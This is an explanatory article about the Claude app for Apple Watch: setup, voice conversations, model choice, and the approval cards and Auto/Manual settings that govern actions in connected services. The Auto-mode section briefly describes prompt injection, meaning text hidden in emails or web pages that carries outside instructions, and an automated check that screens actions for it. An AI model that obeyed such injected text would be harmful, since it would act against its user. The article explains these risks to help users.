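# Claude for Apple Watch: voice chats and approving actions from the wrist

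## What is Claude for Apple Watch, and who can use it?

Claude for Apple Watch is an app that lets people talk with Claude, an AI assistant, from a smartwatch. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, released the app on 1 December 2026 to users on free and paid plans. *Claude is now on Apple Watch* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the launch as global. Users can start a spoken conversation or continue a recent one, and can approve or decline Claude's proposed actions in other services, such as sending a message to a colleague.

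The watch app came in an update to the Claude iPhone app that reached the App Store at 11:42 a.m. Mountain Time, according to Reyes (2026) in *How to Use Claude on Apple Watch*. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude App for Apple Watch* (2026) followed within two hours. Schock (2026), in *Claude gibt es jetzt als Apple-Watch-App*, found that the German App Store listing now included the Apple Watch among the supported devices, but the version notes mentioned only bug fixes. Anthropic also had not announced the app beforehand in *Release notes*, its dated list of changes to Claude, where the newest entry in late November was dated 6 November and covered tracking spending by project.

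Anthropic's instructions are on its help page, *Use Claude for Apple Watch*, and the press has relied heavily on that page. Keverenge and Gizchina's *Claude Arrives on Apple Watch With Voice AI for Free Users* (2026) both link to it, and neither links to a press release. So when several reports agree on a detail, they are often repeating Anthropic rather than confirming the detail independently.

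### Chats, tools and actions

In the App Store, Anthropic describes itself as a research company that builds safe and dependable AI tools, and Claude as an assistant for writing, research, programming and working through hard questions. Claude has several models that differ in strength and speed (Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), and users can switch between them from the watch. People can use the same account on the watch, on the website and in the computer and phone apps.

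A chat is a single conversation with Claude, including everything already written or spoken in it. The user's account saves these chats. When the user reopens one, Claude can draw on what came earlier, so the user can ask a follow-up without repeating the background, as Keverenge notes. Someone who planned a trip with Claude on their phone in the morning could ask about it from the watch in the afternoon. Gizchina's writer, who installed the app on an Apple Watch Ultra, thought this was more useful than it may first seem. Anthropic promises only *recent* chats on the watch and doesn't say how far back the list goes.

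Without a connected tool, Claude can only answer questions. A connected tool is an outside service, such as Gmail or Slack, that the user has linked to Claude. Anthropic calls the link a connector. Some tools only let Claude look up information, such as by searching a mailbox. Others let it take actions, such as sending a message.

Anthropic's demonstration video shows how the company intends the app to be used. As Keverenge describes it, Claude checks the rollout of a mobile app, which is the gradual release of a new version to a growing share of its users. Claude then raises that share from 10% to 25% and notifies the team's launch channel. Those last two actions affect other people, by putting new software on users' phones and sending colleagues a message, which explains why the app has a screen where Claude asks permission before using a tool. The company's demonstration is not evidence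 of how reliably Claude does such work for ordinary customers.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Brings Claude to Apple Watch*, reports that Robert Bye, a product manager on the Claude team, posted a short demo on X and recommended the app for times when it's awkward to reach for a phone, such as while running or between meetings.

What a person can do from the watch therefore depends mostly on which services they have already connected to Claude elsewhere. A new user who has connected nothing can talk with Claude and, if they allow it, let it read the watch's location, calendar and reminders. An office worker who has connected mail, messaging and file storage can also direct work in those services from the watch. What a particular tool permits can change too. Claude could only search and read through the Microsoft 365 connector until July 2026, when Anthropic added the ability to send email,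 manage calendar events and update files if an organisation's administrators agree. The help page for the watch does not list which connectors work there.

### The watch and the iPhone

Claude for Apple Watch requires two pieces of hardware, each running recent software. The watch needs version 26 or later of watchOS, Apple's operating system for its watches. Anthropic doesn't name specific models, so any watch that can install watchOS 26 meets this requirement. Reyes and Keverenge give the same list of watches that can.

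| Apple Watch line | Can run the app | Cannot run it |
|---|---|---|
| Series | Series 6 and newer | Series 5 and older |
| SE | Second generation and newer | First generation |
| Ultra | Every model | None |

A supported model, such as a Series 6, may still need a watchOS update before it can run Claude if its owner hasn't updated it in a couple of years.

The user also needs a paired iPhone with the latest version of the Claude app. The iPhone signs the watch in to the user's Claude account and holds the settings that determine what Claude may read on the watch. After setup, the watch works without the phone nearby, such as on a run, as long as it has Wi-Fi or a cellular connection. About every 14 days, though, it needs the phone close by to sign in again, so people who want to give up the iPhone altogether cannot use the app.

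The same requirement excludes Claude users with Android phones. Anthropic has announced no version for Wear OS, Google's operating system for watches such as the Pixel Watch and the Galaxy Watch. Google's own assistant, Gemini, came to Wear OS a year earlier. Keverenge asked Anthropic whether it was working on a Wear OS version and had received no reply by the time of publication.

Setting up the app takes a few minutes:

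1. The user updates Claude on the iPhone. Anthropic's *How to update Claude for iOS* gives the route: open the App Store, tap the account photo at the top, scroll to the pending updates and tap "Update" next to Claude.
2. The user opens Claude on the iPhone and signs in.
3. The watch app should then appear by itself, because an Apple Watch by default installs the watch versions of apps on its iPhone. If it does not, Reyes directs the user to the Watch app on the phone, where Claude should be under "Available Apps" with an "Install" button.
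4. The user opens Claude on the watch with the iPhone nearby, and the watch signs in without asking for a password.

People are most likely to have trouble with the first step. Reyes identifies 1.261130.19 as the US App Store version that brought the watch app. The version available in late November was 1.261119.19, so a phone that last updated Claude then will have a working Claude app but no watch app to install.

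Once the app is on the watch, the user can also add a complication, a small element on the watch face that shows information or opens an app. Schock and Faisal both report that a single tap on Claude's complication starts voice mode, the feature for spoken conversation. Anthropic's instructions don't mention the complication. They start inside the app, where the user taps "New session" or picks a recent chat. Schock also writes that opening the app immediately starts voice mode, which seems to conflict with those instructions. Anthropic's instructions are the safer guide to the app itself.

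### Plans

Anthropic offers the watch app on all six of its plans: Free, Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise. Pro, Max and Ultra are subscriptions for individuals, while Team and Enterprise are for organisations. The Ultra plan is unrelated to the Apple Watch Ultra.

The watch app is a free part of the iPhone app, and Faisal reports no extra charge for it on any plan, so a person can try Claude on the watch without a subscription. Schock found Claude Pro, which covers Claude as a whole, at 22 euros a month in the German App Store. The help page does not describe a separate usage allowance for the watch, and free use may not be unlimited.

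The app is generally available except on Enterprise plans, where Anthropic turns it off by default. An owner, meaning someone with top-level control over the organisation's Claude account, has to turn it on. Anthropic describes this as the default "at launch", so it may change later. The instructions for Team plans include no such step, so Team members can presumably install the app as soon as they have the right devices. Some organisations cannot use the app at all, mainly because of how they have set up Claude to handle regulated or specially encrypted data.

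Whether an individual can use Claude for Apple Watch depends almost entirely on their hardware. Someone whose Claude account comes from an employer may also face other requirements that are harder to meet.

### Speech, typing and Siri

Anthropic built the watch app around speech. The user talks, Claude answers aloud, and the screen shows whether Claude is listening, thinking or talking. The user taps to start a conversation, mute the microphone, change a setting or answer a request for permission.

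Users probably can't type questions in the launch version of the watch app. Anthropic's instructions cover talking and tapping but not a keyboard, MacRumors describes an app that takes voice input, and Gizchina's hands-on account doesn't mention a text field. Anthropic doesn't explicitly rule out typing, and an update could add it. Without typing, someone in a meeting or a quiet train carriage can do little in the app except tap, whereas on a phone they could type instead of speaking. People who have difficulty speaking would face this problem all the time.

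The emphasis on speech also suits some requests better than others. Gizchina's writer thinks a smartwatch is good for quick questions, ideas and short conversations, but not for long answers. Schock says longer answers are easier to hear than to read on the small display. These are early impressions from the first day or so, but they are what one would expect given the screen's size.

Claude is an app and does not replace Siri, the assistant built into the watch's operating system. The user has to open Claude from the list of apps or through the complication. Neither Anthropic's instructions nor the launch reports describe a way to make Claude the watch's default assistant or to activate it with a spoken phrase.

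Claude and Siri also differ in what they can do with the watch's own data. With permission, Claude can read the calendar and reminders, but it cannot create or change entries. Faisal concludes that users still have to do their scheduling through Siri or on the phone. For example, a user could ask Claude which of tomorrow's meetings needs the most preparation, but would have to ask Siri to set a reminder to prepare. Schock rates Claude well above Siri's standard answers for follow-up questions and explanations, but offers no test to support this. Even if that is right, Apple Watch owners have to remember which assistant does what.

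Claude on Apple Watch probably can't read the exercise, sleep and heart rate data that many people wear the watch to record. Anthropic lists only location, calendar and reminders as data that Claude can read on the watch. Since January 2026, Pro and Max subscribers in the United States have been able to ask Claude about their health and fitness data in the phone apps, so they should expect to use their phone for those questions.

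## How does a spoken conversation on the watch work?

Conversations on the watch use voice mode, which Anthropic also offers in its phone, desktop and web apps. Someone walking to a job interview, for example, can rehearse by tapping "New session" and asking Claude to play the interviewer. An animation on the watch shows that Claude is listening while they speak, thinking when they finish, and then talking as it asks the first question aloud. The cycle repeats when they answer.

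The user can tell from the animation why the watch is silent. If it still shows that Claude is listening, Claude hasn't yet recognised that the user has finished speaking. If it shows that Claude is thinking, an answer should be on its way.

During the conversation, the user can mute the microphone, change the volume, end the conversation or open the settings for Claude's voice, language, speaking speed and model. Someone who runs into a colleague while rehearsing with Claude can mute the microphone, talk to the colleague and then carry on.

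A phone call or music can also interrupt the conversation. Anthropic says the conversation sometimes continues by itself afterwards, and if it doesn't, the user taps "Resume". Anthropic doesn't say whether a conversation continues when the user lowers their wrist and the screen dims. This matters because people who are walking or running will do that often.

### Taking turns

Claude and the user speak in turns. Claude listens, pauses to think and then responds, according to Anthropic's *Think through hard problems in voice mode* (2026). Some other voice assistants are full-duplex, meaning they can listen and talk at the same time. The Next Web's *Claude’s new voice mode isn’t chasing natural. It’s chasing your to-do list* describes Claude as less fluid in practice than ChatGPT, which had gained a full-duplex voice a few weeks earlier.

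Voice mode is hands-free by default. Claude listens the whole time and answers when it detects a natural pause. Anthropic's *Use voice mode*, the general help page for the feature, says users can speak at their own pace. But Claude could mistake a pause for the end of an answer, for example when someone in a mock interview needs several seconds to think of their biggest weakness.

If Claude cuts in, the user can start speaking again, and Claude will stop and listen. They can interrupt a long or misdirected answer the same way. The watch instructions don't describe interrupting Claude, but they link to the general help page, so it probably works on the watch too. Anthropic also suggests pausing less between thoughts and asking the parts of a complicated question one at a time.

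Anthropic hasn't published how Claude detects that a speaker has finished. A voice assistant can wait for a set length of silence, or it can also consider whether the words so far make a complete sentence. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic оновлює голосовий режим Клода*, reports that when Anthropic updated voice mode in July, it did not describe in any detail its voice stack (the software that handles speech, not the Claude model that generates the replies).

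On a phone, people who have trouble with pauses or background noise can switch to push-to-talk. They hold a button while speaking and then release it, so Claude doesn't have to guess when they have finished. Anthropic recommends this for busy streets, crowded rooms and places where other people are talking nearby. Someone might prefer a watch to a phone in these places, but Anthropic doesn't mention push-to-talk in its watch instructions.

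Muting can partly serve the same purpose. A user on a noisy street could mute the microphone while Claude is talking, so a passer-by's voice doesn't interrupt the answer, and unmute it to reply. But this takes two taps per turn and doesn't help Claude tell the user's voice from others while the microphone is on.

The phone apps also let people switch to typing during a spoken conversation, which is useful for web addresses and code. Anthropic's *How to choose between voice mode and dictation* suggests adding a document to a conversation and then talking through it. The watch instructions don't describe a way to add a file, but someone could presumably add the document on their phone and continue the same chat on the watch.

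It is hard to judge how well voice chats work on the watch so soon after the launch. In *Claude's voice mode just got smarter*, Bonifacic (2026) wrote in July that voice mode hadn't been the most reliable. The July update brought stronger models but kept the same voice system, so, as The Next Web noted, it didn't improve how Claude handles interruptions. Anthropic promised more news later in the year. The watch instructions don't suggest that the app has a new voice system, so voice chats will probably have the same strengths and weaknesses as on the phone, with a smaller microphone and often more noise.

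### Choosing a model

In voice mode, the user can choose a model family but not a specific generation. Haiku is the fastest family, while Sonnet and Opus are better suited to hard problems. Voice mode starts with the family the user last chose in a text chat and uses the latest generation of that family. According to Anthropic's release notes, the latest generations in late November 2026 were Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, all released since September.

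Free users get Haiku, while paid plans include more capable models, so the model setting on the watch matters mainly to subscribers.

Anthropic also says that voice mode uses the fastest version of whichever model the user selects, but doesn't explain how that version differs from the one in text chat. It may spend less time reasoning before it answers, which could make a spoken answer from Opus somewhat weaker than a typed one. Someone who gets a doubtful answer to an important question on the watch could ask the question again in text.

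A stronger model isn't always better for conversation, because people are less willing to wait ten seconds for a watch to speak than for a written report. Haiku should be good enough for most short questions, and Opus makes more sense for weighing two job offers on a long walk.

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's help page for voice mode still said that Claude Fable, which ranks above Opus in Anthropic's range, was not available there. The watch app came out three weeks later, and its instructions say that users can change the model but don't list the options. The release notes up to late November don't record any change to Fable's availability, but this is weak evidence because they also left out the big voice update in July.

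Fable is therefore probably still unavailable for conversations on the watch. Paying users can check in the model setting. Anthropic doesn't say which model voice mode starts with if the user's last text chat was with Fable. Not having Fable may matter little for most purposes, because when Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 in September, it said the model matched Fable 5.1, then the newest Fable, on most work.

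### Languages and voices

Anthropic's July announcement listed ten languages for voice mode: English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese (Brazil) and Spanish (Latin America or Spain). All plans include every language, but support for languages other than English is still in beta.

Claude doesn't detect the user's language automatically. The user has to select it in the voice settings or ask Claude aloud to switch, even mid-conversation. Changing the language of the app's menus doesn't change the voice language, so a German speaker who uses the Claude app in German may find that voice mode is still set to English when they first try it on the watch. They can change it in the watch's own settings.

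The lack of automatic language detection could be awkward for people who mix languages. Anthropic suggests using voice mode to practise a foreign language, but a learner of Italian may well fall back on English for a word or a whole question, which Claude may then understand less well. On the watch, Claude may ask aloud for permission to use a connected tool and accept a spoken answer, but only in English.

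Claude speaks in one of several preset voices. In 2025 there were five: Buttery, Airy, Mellow, Glassy and Rounded. Anthropic keeps the selection small and doesn't let people add their own voices, to stop anyone from using voice mode to imitate a real person.

### Transcripts and usage limits

Claude saves a text transcript of each spoken conversation in the user's chat history, alongside their typed chats. Someone who rehearsed for an interview on the way there could reread their answers on their phone in the waiting room. Anthropic gives the example of someone who talks through a meeting from memory just after it ends and later asks for the decisions and action items as text. The watch suits this use because the user can record a thought immediately and read it later on a larger screen.

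Claude can also draw on memory and past conversations in voice mode, as it can in text, so a remark made on a walk may come up again weeks later in a chat at a desk. Unlike most phone calls, a voice chat on the watch leaves a written record. Anthropic's help page for voice mode says that the text is saved but doesn't say what happens to the audio.

Spoken conversations count towards the same usage limits as typed ones, so talking on the watch probably leaves less usage for the phone and computer. Anthropic gives no current figure for how much conversation each plan allows.

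Willison (2025), in *Using voice mode on Claude Mobile Apps*, quotes Anthropic's 2025 limit for free users as roughly 20 to 30 voice messages before they had to wait. Tech Edition's *Anthropic introduces voice mode for Claude chatbot* (2025) reports the same numbers but calls them conversations. Willison's version is more likely to be right because he quotes Anthropic's details. The difference is large, since a single interview rehearsal could easily use 20 messages. The models have changed since then, so the figure is only a rough guide to what free users can expect on the watch.

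If Claude stops responding during a conversation, the user may have reached the limit. Anthropic suggests checking this first, then leaving and re-entering voice mode and checking the internet connection.

### From the 2025 beta to the watch

Anthropic began testing voice mode in its phone apps on 27 May 2025. The first version worked only in English and wasn't available on computers. Users still had to touch the screen during a conversation, although some reports called voice mode hands-free. Johnivan (2025), in *Speak With Claude AI App in Real-Time Interactions*, explains that users tapped an upward arrow to send each message and a stop button to interrupt the answer. This design would have been tiresome on a watch, where every tap requires the other hand.

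Anthropic added hands-free conversation in the first half of 2026, which made a watch app practical. Anthropic doesn't give the exact month. It later said that people had mostly asked quick questions before the change, and then started using voice mode for longer sessions on real business problems. Support for languages other than English followed in June, according to *Claude's voice mode is getting a lot more useful* (Gangwar, 2026).

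On 23 July 2026 Anthropic released a larger update that let users on paid plans choose Sonnet or Opus and let Claude use connected tools such as Gmail, Slack and Canva during a spoken conversation. Paying subscribers had already been able to use voice mode with Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs in 2025, as Johnivan reported at the time. The July update added many more services and extended tool use to free users. MacRumors' *Claude Voice Mode Gains Opus and Sonnet Model Support* (2026) notes that they could connect one tool.

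Sources disagree about which model voice mode used before July. Anthropic's July announcement said that voice mode had until then run only on Haiku, which the company had chosen for speed, and several news reports repeated this. But when voice mode launched in May 2025, Engadget's *Anthropic brings web search to free Claude users* and Tech Edition both reported that it used Sonnet 4 by default, and SiliconANGLE (2025) added that users could switch to other models.

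These statements cannot both be true of the whole period. Most likely, Anthropic launched voice mode with Sonnet 4 and moved it to Haiku later, perhaps when it introduced hands-free conversation and needed quicker replies. Anthropic has published no date for such a change. If so, the July update restored a choice of models that early users once had, and Anthropic's "only" was a simplification. The 2025 reports may instead have all relied on the same mistaken information, but this seems less likely because they are fairly specific and appeared fairly independently.

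Anthropic also appears to have had outside help with the voice. Willison quotes a notice on Anthropic's trust centre, its security and compliance website, stating that the company had added ElevenLabs, a voice AI startup, as of 29 May 2025. Tech Edition writes that Anthropic had reportedly been in talks with ElevenLabs and Amazon that March. Whether ElevenLabs has any part in the voice on the watch is not public.

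### What needs a connection

The watch provides the microphone, speaker, screen and buttons. The Claude models run in data centres, so each answer comes over the internet. Anthropic doesn't describe an offline mode, so someone who loses their signal in a tunnel should expect Claude to stop answering until the signal returns.

Where a user can go without their phone depends on which watch they have. Many Apple Watches have no cellular connection, so their owners can leave the phone behind only where the watch can join a Wi-Fi network, such as at home or in the office. Anywhere else, they would need a cellular model and a mobile plan for it.

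On a poor connection, a spoken answer can sound choppy or cut out, whereas a written one is still readable if it arrives in bursts. If the audio breaks up, Anthropic advises users to check their connection, close other demanding apps and make sure the battery has enough charge, because voice uses more power than text. Anthropic wrote this advice for phones and computers, which have much larger batteries than a watch, and it gives no figures for how quickly a conversation drains the watch's battery.

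Using several connected tools at once can add a short delay, so a request to summarise today's email and check it against the calendar may take noticeably longer than a general question. Voice mode also cannot show every result on the screen.

Anthropic hasn't said how the app divides the remaining work. The watch may transcribe speech itself or send the audio elsewhere for processing. Anthropic's *Building intelligent apps for Apple platforms with Claude*, a June 2026 developer guide, describes one way other companies' apps could divide the work. In a study app, for example, Apple's on-device model could define a term, and the app could send the student's harder follow-up questions to Claude.

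Claude for Apple Watch, Anthropic's own app, can't depend on that method on every watch, because the method requires watchOS 27 and the app also runs on watchOS 26. The guide confirms that Claude itself needs a connection, even in apps that can do some of their processing on the watch.

### Chats that hold longer tasks

On 16 September 2026, Anthropic began to merge ordinary chats with Claude Cowork, which had been a separate part of the app for much longer tasks. In Cowork, Claude works through a task in several steps, using the person's files and tools, and produces something like a report or a spreadsheet. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* explains that in the new version, every conversation starts as a chat, and Claude uses Cowork's abilities when a task needs them.

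The new version is gradually reaching people on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans. On Team and Enterprise plans, availability depends on whether the organisation has turned it on. According to Anthropic, people who no longer see separate "Chat" and "Cowork" options at the message box have the new version.

Long tasks would suit a watch in that it would not need to stay connected while Claude works. Cowork can run a task remotely, so it continues even after the user closes their laptop. The user could ask Claude to build a presentation while at their desk, then use the watch on the way to lunch to check how it was going and tell Claude to leave out the section on pricing.

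Anthropic hasn't shown that this works from the watch. It says Cowork is available in the web, desktop and mobile apps, and doesn't mention the watch. The best evidence that it works is indirect. Anthropic's help page says the new version of voice mode works in any conversation, even while Claude is in the middle of a task. The watch app uses voice mode and lists recent chats, so a chat with a task in it may well appear there. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the list includes every kind of chat, and its demonstration video for the watch shows a few quick actions in connected tools, which is a much smaller job.

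People on the old version with separate options are less likely to reach their tasks from the watch, because voice mode doesn't work in the separate Cowork. They can still follow the work on their phone. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* says that when Claude needs a decision only the user can make, the question goes to the user's phone. An Apple Watch normally shows notifications from a locked iPhone, so the user may also see the question on their wrist, but they may need the phone to answer it.

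## How does Claude get permission to act or to read personal data?

When Claude needs permission on the watch, it shows an approval card. For example, if a user asks Claude to tell a colleague on Slack that they will be late, the card appears before Claude sends the message. The user can tap "Show details" to see the request before choosing "Allow once", "Always allow" or "Decline".

The card has no "Always allow" option when Claude requests access to the location, calendar or reminders on the watch itself. The user has to tap a button because Claude doesn't accept spoken answers to these requests.

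| What Claude wants to use | "Allow once" | "Always allow" | "Decline" | Spoken "yes" or "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A connected tool, such as Gmail or Slack | Yes | Yes | Yes | In English, if Claude asks aloud |
| Location, calendar or reminders on the watch | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Claude may not show a card if the user has already given a lasting permission or if the chat is in Auto, a setting that lets Claude take some actions without asking.

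### What each answer permits

"Allow once" permits only the request on the card. If the user sends a second Slack message ten minutes later, they should expect a second card.

"Decline" stops the request. Anthropic doesn't describe any lasting effect, so Claude can probably ask for the same thing again later. The card appears during a conversation, so the user can also tell Claude what was wrong, such as the recipient or the wording, and wait for a new card.

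Anthropic says that if the user chooses "Always allow" for a connected tool, the choice applies everywhere they use Claude. Someone who taps it for sending email while out on a run has also allowed Claude to send email without asking when they use it on their laptop.

It is less clear how much of a service a single "Always allow" covers, because Anthropic uses the word "tool" both for a whole service, such as Google Calendar, and for each function Claude can use within it. *Google Calendar*, Anthropic's connector directory page for the service, lists nine functions, including searching for, creating and deleting events. Allowing Claude to use all nine is a much bigger decision than allowing it only to search.

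The settings on the website suggest that the permission usually covers less than the whole service. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes a separate row for each function and says that a user can choose "Always allow" for a function or for its group. So a tap on the watch most likely covers either the function Claude wanted to use or its group, but Anthropic doesn't say which the watch card offers. Until it does, users who want to permanently permit only one kind of action would do better to set this on a computer, where they can see what they are choosing.

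An employer can also limit these permissions. For instance, Anthropic lets organisations decide whether members can skip approval for functions that change something.

### Withdrawing a permission

Anthropic's watch instructions don't include a way to take back "Always allow". The user can do it on the Claude website or in the desktop app:

1. Open "Customize" and then "Connectors".
2. Select the service, such as Gmail.
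3. Open the "Permissions" tab.
4. Find the function, such as sending email, and choose a different permission.

In the last step, choosing "Needs approval" brings back the card in some chats, but Claude can still use the function without asking in a chat set to Auto. "Always ask" brings the card back in every chat, and "Blocked" prevents Claude from using the function. Anthropic is still introducing "Always ask" gradually, so some users won't see it yet.

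Anthropic warns that choosing "Always allow", including in a chat or on a phone, overrides an "Always ask" setting on the user's computer. Anthropic doesn't mention the watch here, but the effect is presumably the same, because "Always allow" on the watch applies everywhere.

"Always ask" also applies only to the function the user sets it for, so Claude may be able to get the same information another way. For example, if a user has Claude ask before reading their email, Claude might still find the time of a job interview in their calendar without asking.

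The most thorough option is to disconnect the service, which Anthropic says users can do at any time in the settings. Claude can then no longer read from the service or act in it, so this makes more sense for a service the user no longer needs than for one where they regret a single tap.

### Saying "yes" instead of tapping

In English, Claude may ask for permission aloud as well as showing the card, and the user can answer "yes" or "no". This is useful for someone carrying shopping or riding a bicycle.

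Anthropic doesn't say whether a spoken "yes" means "Allow once" or "Always allow", but "Allow once" is much more likely. A person who says "yes" to "Shall I send this to Tom?" is agreeing to one message, and it would be strange for the app to treat that as permission for all future messages on every device. Users can check by making a similar request afterwards in a chat set to Manual, where Claude asks before acting. If no card appears, they can look at the permission on the website.

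Anthropic also doesn't say whether Claude checks who is speaking. Its instructions for voice mode don't describe a step for teaching Claude to recognise the user's voice. Since other voices nearby can confuse hands-free conversation, a colleague's "yes" to someone else might count as an answer to Claude. Muting the microphone and tapping the card should avoid this.

Anthropic says only that Claude may ask aloud, so users can't rely on hearing a question before every action. Someone who isn't looking at the watch could miss a silent card and wonder why Claude has stopped.

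### When Auto replaces the question

Anthropic's watch instructions mention Auto in only one sentence. The detailed rules are in its instructions for Cowork, and they also matter for ordinary chats because Anthropic is merging Cowork and chats.

In the merged version, users choose between Auto and Manual at the message box. That choice and the function's permission determine what happens next.

| Permission for the function | In a Manual chat | In an Auto chat |
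|---|---|---|
| "Always allow" | Claude goes ahead | Claude goes ahead, usually without an automated check |
| "Needs approval" | Claude asks | Claude goes ahead unless an automated check finds the action risky |
| "Always ask" | Claude asks | Claude asks |
| "Blocked" | Claude can't use it | Claude can't use it |

The automated check reviews an action before it runs, looking for problems such as private data leaving the user's account or prompt injection, which is text hidden in an email or web page to give Claude someone else's instructions. If the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Claude goes back to asking about each step. Anthropic says the check can miss risky actions and recommends that people closely supervise work involving money, important files or messages sent in their name.

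In an Auto chat, "Always allow" therefore saves the user a tap and also removes the automated check for that function. But if the service has marked the function as destructive, for example because it deletes data, the check still runs or Claude asks for permission.

This makes "Always allow" a particularly bad answer to some cards. In an Auto chat, Claude may be asking because the check blocked something, so a user who taps "Always allow" to stop the interruptions could switch off the check for the function that had just caused concern. "Allow once" approves the current request and leaves the check in place for the next one.

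Many watch users will probably have Auto without having chosen it. Anthropic announced in an October note added to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that Auto would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By late November it was also introducing this default on the Ultra plan. Enterprise chats normally start in Manual. Anthropic doesn't list the Free plan as getting the new default, so free users are more likely to see a card each time.

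When Anthropic expanded voice mode in July, it wrote that Claude would ask for permission before using a connected tool. Since the change, that is still a fair description of Manual, but in Auto Claude may send an email without asking. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* likewise describes approval for each action in Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive as the default only outside Auto.

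Anthropic doesn't list this setting among those on the watch, so it isn't clear how a user would check or change it there. A chat that began in Manual on the phone presumably stays in Manual when the user continues it on the watch. New chats are harder to predict. Anthropic says that if someone last chose Manual in a particular browser or app, new conversations in that browser or app keep starting in Manual. A person who always uses Manual on their laptop could therefore tap "New session" on the watch and get Auto.

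"Always ask" is the safer choice for actions where a mistake would be serious, because it doesn't depend on how the chat started. A manager could choose it for sending email and still let Claude search the mailbox without asking.

### Similar words in other Anthropic products

Anthropic uses many of the same terms in its browser and programming products, but with different rules. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers an extension that lets Claude use websites in Chrome. In the extension, "Always allow actions on this site" applies to one website, and Claude still asks before downloading a file or entering sensitive information. Anthropic also prohibits Claude from making purchases or permanently deleting emails through the extension, whatever the user has permitted.

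These protections may not apply on the watch. Anthropic doesn't mention a similar list of prohibited actions in its watch instructions, and what Claude can do there depends on the functions of each connected service. The Google Calendar connector, for example, has a function for deleting events.

Anthropic has published tests of how well Auto's automated check catches dangerous commands in Claude Code, its programming product, but no comparable figures for everyday actions in chats. Anthropic says it used the findings to improve Auto in all its products. Even so, a check that is good at spotting a command that wipes a database may be worse at spotting a tactless message to a client.

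### Location, calendar and reminders

The user controls Claude's access to the watch's location, calendar and reminders in Claude on the iPhone, under "Settings" and then "Connectors". Each has three options:

- **Always:** Claude reads the information without asking.
- **Ask:** Claude shows a card each time.
- **Never:** Claude doesn't read it.

With "Ask", someone who wants to know whether they have time for lunch before their next meeting would get a card with "Allow once" and "Decline". If they asked again an hour later, they would get another card. They can stop these requests only by changing the setting on the phone, so a hurried tap on the watch can't give Claude lasting access to their location.

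Users may already have given Claude permission on the phone, though. Anthropic's *Use Claude with iOS apps* explains that the iPhone app offers "Always allow" when Claude wants to use the location or calendar. Because the watch follows the iPhone's settings, Claude may read the calendar on the watch without showing a card if the user tapped this option months ago. Anthropic doesn't explain how the older choice carries over, so it is worth checking the three settings before first using the watch app.

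Claude may also need a separate system permission the first time, because Apple controls what an app can read. If a user has chosen "Always" in Claude but refused Apple's request, Claude still can't answer questions about their calendar.

Calendar access has one more condition. In the iPhone app, users can select which calendars Claude may read, but Anthropic says that if they select only some of them, Claude can't read any calendar on the watch. For example, someone who shares their work calendar but keeps a family calendar private would have to share both for Claude to read either one on the watch. Anthropic gives no reason for this rule.

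When Claude lacks access to something, the user can check "On this device" in Claude's settings on the watch. A row there will show that Claude needs system permission or that the user hasn't selected all calendars. Location isn't available on Team and Enterprise plans, so a consultant with a work account who wants a café near a client's office has to tell Claude where the office is.

### Reading on the watch, writing on the phone

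On the watch, Claude can only read the calendar and reminders, even if the user has chosen "Always". In the iPhone app, Claude can also create and change entries. Anthropic's examples include scheduling a dentist appointment for next Friday and adding milk and eggs to a grocery list. However, Claude can't create new reminder lists, and whether it can edit an event depends on who owns the event.

MacStories' *Testing Claude’s Native Integration with Reminders and Calendar on iOS and iPadOS* describes an early test in which the writer asked Claude to find a series of old reviews on the web and create a reminder for each, 15 minutes apart. Claude found the links, requested access to the writer's reminders and added the new ones with the right times. It put them in the default list because it couldn't find the one the writer had named. On the watch, Claude could presumably still find the reviews,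 but the user would have to create the reminders some other way.

Sending messages also works differently on the phone. When Claude drafts a text or an email with the iPhone's own apps, it opens the draft in Messages or Mail, where the user can correct it before pressing send. If Claude sends an email through a connected Gmail account, the approval card may be the user's last chance to stop it.

### Changing a Google Calendar from the watch

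People who use Google Calendar may be able to get around the read-only rule by connecting it directly to Claude, which then uses Google's service rather than the calendar on the device. In the MacStories test, Claude kept looking in the writer's connected Google Calendar until the writer told it to use the system calendar, which shows that the two routes are separate.

Anthropic gives conflicting accounts of whether Claude can change a connected Google Calendar. In its instructions for Google services, Anthropic says that Claude can create, update and delete events, and the connector directory lists a function for each. In July, Anthropic suggested that people using voice mode ask Claude to move a meeting by 30 minutes if they are running late. But in a separate guide to the Google Calendar connector, Anthropic says that Claude can only read the calendar.

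The guide is probably out of date. It also limits the connector to paid plans, but the connector is available to everyone according to Anthropic's general instructions for Google services. The directory's list of functions is more specific and agrees with the July example.

Claude can probably change a connected Google Calendar from the watch, although Anthropic hasn't confirmed it. Anthropic says that connected tools work the same way in voice mode as in text chat. It also states without qualification that Claude can't create or change calendar events from the watch, which would include Google Calendar if read literally, but that sentence comes at the end of a passage about the location, calendar and reminders on the device.

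If so, Faisal's conclusion that users still need Siri or their phone for scheduling is too strong for people with a connected Google Calendar. They can test this by asking Claude on the watch to move an unimportant event "in my Google Calendar". Naming the calendar helps because the same appointment may also appear in the device's own calendar, where Claude can't change it.

### The rollout demonstration

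The app rollout in Anthropic's demonstration video involves more serious changes than moving a meeting. Claude checks the rollout, raises it from 10% to 25% and notifies the launch channel. Keverenge doesn't report which cards appear or how the user answers them, so the following account describes how the three steps would work under Anthropic's rules.

Checking the rollout only reads information, but it could still produce a card, because a user can require approval for functions that read as well as for those that change something. "Always allow" carries the least risk at this step. Claude could then check a rollout without asking, but it couldn't use that permission to alter one, provided the permission covers only the reading function.

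Raising the rollout changes something outside the chat, and here the answers have very different consequences:

- After "Allow once", Claude makes this increase. If the user wants to go from 25% to 50% the next day, Claude asks again.
- After "Always allow", Claude can make the next increase without asking. Anthropic describes no way to limit the permission to a particular app or percentage.
- After "Decline", the rollout stays at 10%, and Claude can ask again if the user changes their mind.

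The missing limit on "Always allow" matters when people give instructions by voice. If a user later says "fifteen percent" and Claude hears "fifty", a card would give them a chance to notice. With a lasting permission, no card would appear, and Claude could release the new version to more than three times as many people as the user intended.

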